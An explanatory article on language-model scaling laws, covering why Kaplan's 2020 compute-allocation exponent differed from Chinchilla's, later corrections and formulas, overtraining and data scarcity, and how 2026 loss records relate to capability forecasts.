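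The last correction was to tune the optimizer settings for each model size. With batches of half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few. Porian and colleagues searched for good settings on models of up to 108 million parameters and extended the trends to the rest. The resulting batch sizes rise from about 40,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, while the learning rate falls from 0.013 to 0.0024. They also adjusted β2, which controls how far back the optimizer averages squared gradients. Small batches give noisier gradients and need a longer average. They performed poorly at the common value of 0.95, so the team used 0.99 for the smaller models.

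With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent came within 0.6% of 0.5. Extrapolating the rule to Chinchilla's budget gives a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. Porian and colleagues tuned every model at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured this answer, but they consider a large bias unlikely. The original settings already suited small models trained at high token-to-parameter ratios, because those runs had enough steps, so further tuning would help them little. The tuned settings also gave an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2, where the team had done no tuning.

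The errors were hard to see in the loss. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small compute budgets and by very little at large ones. In the reproduction of Kaplan's method, the loss was too high and the compute count too low, and these errors nearly cancelled. Its curve of lowest loss against compute almost matches the curve from the fully corrected experiment, although the two imply very different model sizes.

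### Comparing the causes

The two teams agree that how the studies counted parameters or compute is a major cause of the disagreement, that learning-rate tuning matters, and that learning-rate decay plays a small part. Their corrections to the count are nearly the same in practice. Pearce and Song add the embedding table to the parameters, while Porian and colleagues add the output layer to the compute. In a model that uses one table for both, the two corrections add the same number of parameters to the count.

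The two studies differ on warmup, which Pearce and Song did not test. In their simulation, the parameter count alone produces an exponent of 0.74 or more, which leaves nothing to attribute to warmup. Porian and colleagues find that warmup accounts for about 0.10 of the exponent. Pearce and Song also set out to explain Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues focused mainly on the raw 0.88.

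In another experiment, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer settings but restored the old count and the long warmup, and obtained an exponent of 0.717. Kaplan's batch adjustment therefore worked roughly as intended, and the count and the warmup explain most of the remaining gap. This also weakens the support from the similar exponents Henighan and colleagues found in other domains, because they had tuned their smaller models but had the same problems with the count and the warmup.

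How much of the gap each cause explains can depend on the order in which the corrections are made. Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.105 when applied after the count and warmup corrections (from 0.602 to 0.497) and by 0.118 when applied first (from 0.835 to 0.717), so its share is fairly stable. The split between count and warmup is less certain. Correcting the count lowers the exponent by 0.13 in these experiments and by 0.25 in Pearce and Song's tiny models, where embeddings make up more of the total parameters.

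Porian and colleagues' evidence is stronger on scale, because their experiments used about as much compute as Kaplan's, roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song's. Their experiments were still much smaller than DeepMind's. All three causes fade as models grow, because the output layer becomes a negligible share of the model, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to the run, and performance depends less on exact settings. Kaplan's methods would therefore have given a lower exponent on larger models. The advice was wrong because the team extrapolated a slope from small models to sizes where its causes had largely disappeared.

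The training text is another possible cause. DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, higher than on its main dataset, and attributed the difference to the text's higher quality. Porian and colleagues measured 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens.

A version of the learning-rate explanation returned in July 2026, when Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language models at OpenAI, published a blog post that blamed the 2020 result on a bug. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, an article in the Chinese technology press, every model had the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens, and the decay to zero flattened the loss curves near the end, which made further data look useless. The 2024 experiments indicate that this mechanism played a small role at most.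 The best runs at these budgets stopped long before the learning rate had fallen noticeably, so the flattening could not have affected them. The fixed schedule caused a problem mainly through its warmup.

### A formula that joins the two studies

The 2024 papers explain the gap while leaving DeepMind's loss formula as it was. Its separate penalties for size and data imply that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much text the model sees. Kaplan and colleagues had used a different formula for loss in terms of N and D, with the two penalties added inside a power. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, combined the two:

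L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is below 1, extra data makes extra parameters more valuable, and vice versa. The Meta team first looked for an interaction between the two without assuming any formula. They used Farseer, a published set of 404 runs with up to 6.4 billion parameters, to estimate how the benefit of adding parameters changes with the amount of data. This benefit would stay constant under an additive formula, but they found that it changed throughout the data, mostly in the direction expected when k is below 1.

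They then fitted both formulas to part of the data and predicted the loss of the held-out runs. SK-Grid is their own set of 134 runs. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla formula | Skaling formula |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| Farseer, more data | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| Farseer, far beyond both | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| SK-Grid, larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 |
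| SK-Grid, more data | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| SK-Grid, far beyond both | 5.17 | 0.70 |
| Recovered Chinchilla data, larger models | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Recovered Chinchilla data, more data | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer and SK-Grid, but 0.77 on the Chinchilla data, where the new formula has little advantage. The largest improvement, on the sixth row, is based on three runs. Extra flexibility alone does not seem to explain the gains, since a formula with nine constants did worse than Skaling, which has six, in most of the tests.

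The new formula also works with experiments that use less compute. Videau and colleagues refitted it using only small models trained on varying amounts of data and models of varying size trained in short runs. This took about a tenth of the compute on Farseer and a fifth on SK-Grid. On the three distant SK-Grid runs, its error rose only to 1.15%, while the Chinchilla formula's rose to 14.63%.

The outer power k has no direct effect on compute allocation. The model size that minimizes the sum inside the brackets also minimizes that sum raised to a positive power, so the size exponent is still β/(α+β). The recommendation changes only because the fitted values of α and β change. On Farseer, the exponent is about 0.55 with the new formula and a little under 0.5 with the old one. On SK-Grid, the new formula gives about 0.46. Coupling size and data in Kaplan's way therefore does not reproduce Kaplan's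 exponent of 0.73.

Small differences in the exponent still lead to large differences over a long extrapolation. At 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, the optimum is about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla formula fitted to Farseer, and between 20 and 40 under the Skaling formula. That budget is nearly 5,000 times the largest in the 404-run set, so neither figure is reliable. The estimated irreducible loss, E, also changes on Farseer, from 0.45 nats with the Chinchilla formula to 0.03 with the Skaling formula. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the loss could fall almost to zero, because none of their runs came near the floor and a lower k can compensate for a lower E. They add that the choice of batch sizes and learning rates can change how strongly size and data appear to interact, which may partly explain why k differs so much between datasets.

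## What the episode shows about forecasting AI

In the two years after Kaplan and colleagues published their rule in 2020, developers trained ever larger language models on roughly constant amounts of text. The table compares five of these models, listed by Hoffmann and colleagues, with the sizes the rule gives for their compute budgets. The last column shows the compute each model used divided by the minimum needed to reach the same loss, according to Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula.

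| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size under the 2020 rule | Compute used ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 171 billion | 1.9 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 312 billion | 1.6 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 316 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 440 billion | 2.0 |
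| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 649 billion | 2.9 |

All five models were smaller than the rule recommends, so their developers followed its advice only partly. They still used 1.6 to 2.9 times as much compute as necessary, and the oversized models then cost more to run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculated how much extra compute a developer would have needed by following Kaplan's rule exactly. Assuming the Chinchilla law is true, they found that switching to it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023, and by a factor of less than 10 across much of the range that developers now use. They caution that nobody knows how developers chose the sizes of many models, so the figure does not measure the 2020 paper's actual effect. They estimate that replacing LSTMs, an older network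 design, with Transformers had a much larger benefit, a factor of 352 over the same period.

Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules nearly agree within the range of Kaplan's experiments, so the error matters more at larger scales. A developer who tested Kaplan's advice on small models would have found little wrong with it.

### Forecasts that borrowed the laws

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train an AI system with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated how large the model would have to be, partly by comparison with the human brain, and assumed that the data needed to train it grows as N^0.8, where N is model size. This is close to the N^0.74 that Kaplan and colleagues gave as the condition for avoiding overfitting, and far from the N^0.37 implied by their rule for allocating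 compute.

Because of that choice, most of the later correction did not affect the forecast. A model a thousand times larger needs 13 times as much data under the allocation rule, 250 times as much under Cotra's rule, and 1,000 times as much under Chinchilla's. Switching from Cotra's rule to Chinchilla's therefore raises the compute requirement only fourfold, while the forecast's estimates of that requirement ranged over many orders of magnitude.

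The Chinchilla paper soon led to new forecasts. In *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist put Gopher's size and data into the published formula. Gopher's limited size added 0.05 nats to its predicted loss, and its limited data added 0.25. Under the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have had a higher loss than Chinchilla. nostalgebraist concluded that data had become the main constraint on language models and that developers might be running out of it.

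The argument got the general direction right, and developers did move to trillions of tokens. But it relied on constants that Epoch AI later corrected. With the corrected constants, Gopher's data penalty is 0.13 nats, and a larger model could have made up for the missing text. A model with about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens would match Chinchilla, using nearly seven times as much compute.

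In their 2022 paper *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text by about 2026. In 2024 they revised the date to between 2026 and 2032 and estimated the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens. They had originally separated high-quality sources such as books and papers from ordinary web text, but newer evidence showed that carefully filtered web text works well and that models can benefit from training on the same text several times. The weak point in the first forecast was its estimate of how much text was usable, not the scaling law.

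Progress on exams also surprised forecasters. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted a top score of 63.4% on the MMLU exam by June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022, 15 months early, with the same compute budget as Gopher. People who extrapolated from past models were in effect assuming that those models' inefficiency would continue, and Chinchilla removed part of it in a single step. Better training methods also contributed.

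### Training beyond the Chinchilla ratio

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter does not include the compute needed to run the model after training, which is about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. A developer who expects heavy use should train a smaller model for longer.

According to the refit formula, a model with 36 billion parameters, half the optimum for Chinchilla's budget, matches the optimal model's loss if it trains on 3.4 trillion tokens, or about 94 per parameter. Training it takes 26% more compute, but it then uses half as much compute for each token it processes. After about 2 trillion tokens of use, its total compute, including training, falls below the larger model's.

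Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. For the largest version, it fitted its own scaling law to small runs, which gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.6 trillion tokens. It then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter. Meta still used the Chinchilla method to choose that model's size, although the ratio was about twice Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter.

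Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that developers now overtrain leading models by up to 100 times relative to Chinchilla, which would mean up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Besides the cost of serving users, they give reinforcement learning as a reason. In this later stage of training, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so a smaller model saves compute even before it reaches users.

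### When text is scarce

Overtraining uses up text quickly. At 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a 15-trillion-parameter model, using 2.7 × 10^28 FLOPs. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a 150-billion-parameter model would use up the same stock with a hundredth of that compute.

Once D can no longer grow, the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula is fixed, and a developer with spare compute can lower the loss only by enlarging the model or repeating the text. If repetition stops helping, the extra compute has to go into size, and the number of tokens per parameter falls again. Kaplan and colleagues gave similar advice in 2020 because they thought large models needed little additional data, whereas here the developer would like more data and cannot get it.

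Experiments disagree about the best balance between enlarging a model and training it repeatedly on the same text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as new text. Beyond the usual optimum, it recommended putting more of the extra compute into further passes than into parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim et al., 2025) found that large models can make much better use of repeated text if the developer discourages memorization more strongly. Kim and colleagues raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, to about 30 times its usual value. The loss then kept falling as they enlarged the model, up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens, or one token for every seven parameters. Their runs were tiny by current standards and did not treat compute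 as a constraint, whereas a company serving millions of users still has a reason to keep its model small.

Filtering the text involves a similar trade-off. Patel and Han argue that a small model benefits from carefully selected text because its capacity is limited. A large model may do better with a bigger, less selective collection, since strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to train on it dozens of times.

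### The danger of fitting at one ratio

Developers who train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter need a formula that works at those ratios. Many fit their formulas to runs at only one or a few ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) showed why such fits extrapolate badly.

If every run has k tokens per parameter, then D = kN, and the two penalties become A/N^α and B/(k^β × N^β). When α and β are nearly equal, then as the model grows, both penalties shrink at nearly the same rate. The runs then determine only the sum of the penalties, so the fit cannot separate the loss due to limited size from the loss due to limited text.

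If both exponents are 0.35 and all runs use 20 tokens per parameter, A = 400 and B = 1,000 predict the same loss at every model size as A = 600 and B = 429. For a model with 1 billion parameters, both pairs give a total penalty of 0.53 nats. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair predicts a penalty of 0.39 nats and the second 0.47. More runs at 20 tokens per parameter could not show which pair is right.

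Kricheli and colleagues proved that the problem grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. Correcting the Chinchilla fit narrowed this gap from about 0.054 to 0.018, so a design with a single ratio would be roughly nine times more fragile than the original constants suggest.

They also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, sets of runs that varied size and data independently gave better predictions of unseen runs than sets limited to twelve fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. Of 24 published studies whose designs they could check, 13 failed their test for adequate variety. Most of the 13 failed narrowly. Their fits are still of some use, but they leave the division between size and data poorly determined. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. The Chinchilla formula is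 therefore a better guide to overtraining than many newer ones, although 2,000 tokens per parameter is outside its range too.

### Loss under a fixed recipe, and changes of recipe

Scaling laws have their best record in predicting the loss a larger run will reach if the developer changes only scale. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the company's 2023 technical report, the law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code.

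A forecast of loss can be accurate even when the rule for allocating compute is wrong, as happened in Porian and colleagues' reproduction of the 2020 method. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the allocation rule behind it is the best one.

A law fitted to one recipe also cannot predict the next improvement. Patel and Han combined the published training methods and the text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, using better data was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and using better models was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. A forecast that extended a 2019 curve to 2025 would have missed both gains.

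Small experiments can also mislead developers about how much an improvement will help at scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolate the gap to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Most of the other changes they tested helped about equally at every scale. Patel and Han suspect that better data helps large models less than small ones. A developer who ranks ideas by testing them on small models can therefore choose the wrong ones, much as the 2020 team arrived at the wrong exponent.

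### The 2026 loss records

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should track log-perplexity, another name for the loss in nats per token, to follow progress and set shared safety limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

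The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the loss over time on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. The analysis covers 13 models and leaves OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

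This seems at first to contradict the scaling laws. If the training recipe stays fixed and compute grows by a constant factor each year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's drop should be smaller than the last.

A rough calculation suggests that the slow years were stranger than the faster progress since February. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the training compute of notable models. At the Chinchilla refit's exponent of 0.178, that growth would remove about 22% of the reducible loss each year. A loss of 0.9 would fall by 0.20 in the first year if the floor were zero and by 0.09 if the floor were 0.5. The pace since February lies between these figures, while the earlier pace was at most a quarter of the lower one. This is only a plausibility check, because the exponent comes from DeepMind's mix of text and may not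 hold for OpenAI's code.

It fits an explanation from the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied its accumulated research and unused compute within a few months. The acceleration would then be largely catching up, and could end once the backlog is used up. Pachocki expects more, and writes that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. The two views imply different rates of improvement for the next few models.

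The record plots loss against date, so it cannot test either scaling law directly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without compute figures, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of larger budgets from that of better training methods. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, which could shift the loss per token if the company did not correct for it. The post also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. It calls this unlikely but notes that the sample of held-out text is small.

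### From loss to capabilities

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

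That omission is large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as it had before. A forecaster who watched only OpenAI's loss would have expected capabilities to stagnate during that period.

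In 2026 the mismatch reversed when the loss curve broke its trend but two capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as long chains of reasoning, and that loss does not measure this difference.

Forecasts of specific skills have sometimes worked when researchers measured the link between loss and the skill. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of its compute. Meta extrapolated Llama 3's score on a science exam over four orders of magnitude of compute and underestimated it only slightly. Both teams had data from smaller models that could already do some of the task. OpenAI's post says that further transformative capabilities should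 appear as loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but a loss value alone does not show which capabilities those will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

Limiting the loss developers may reach would also make loss a worse predictor of capabilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Developers would also have reason to improve reinforcement learning instead, which could keep raising capabilities while the loss stayed the same.
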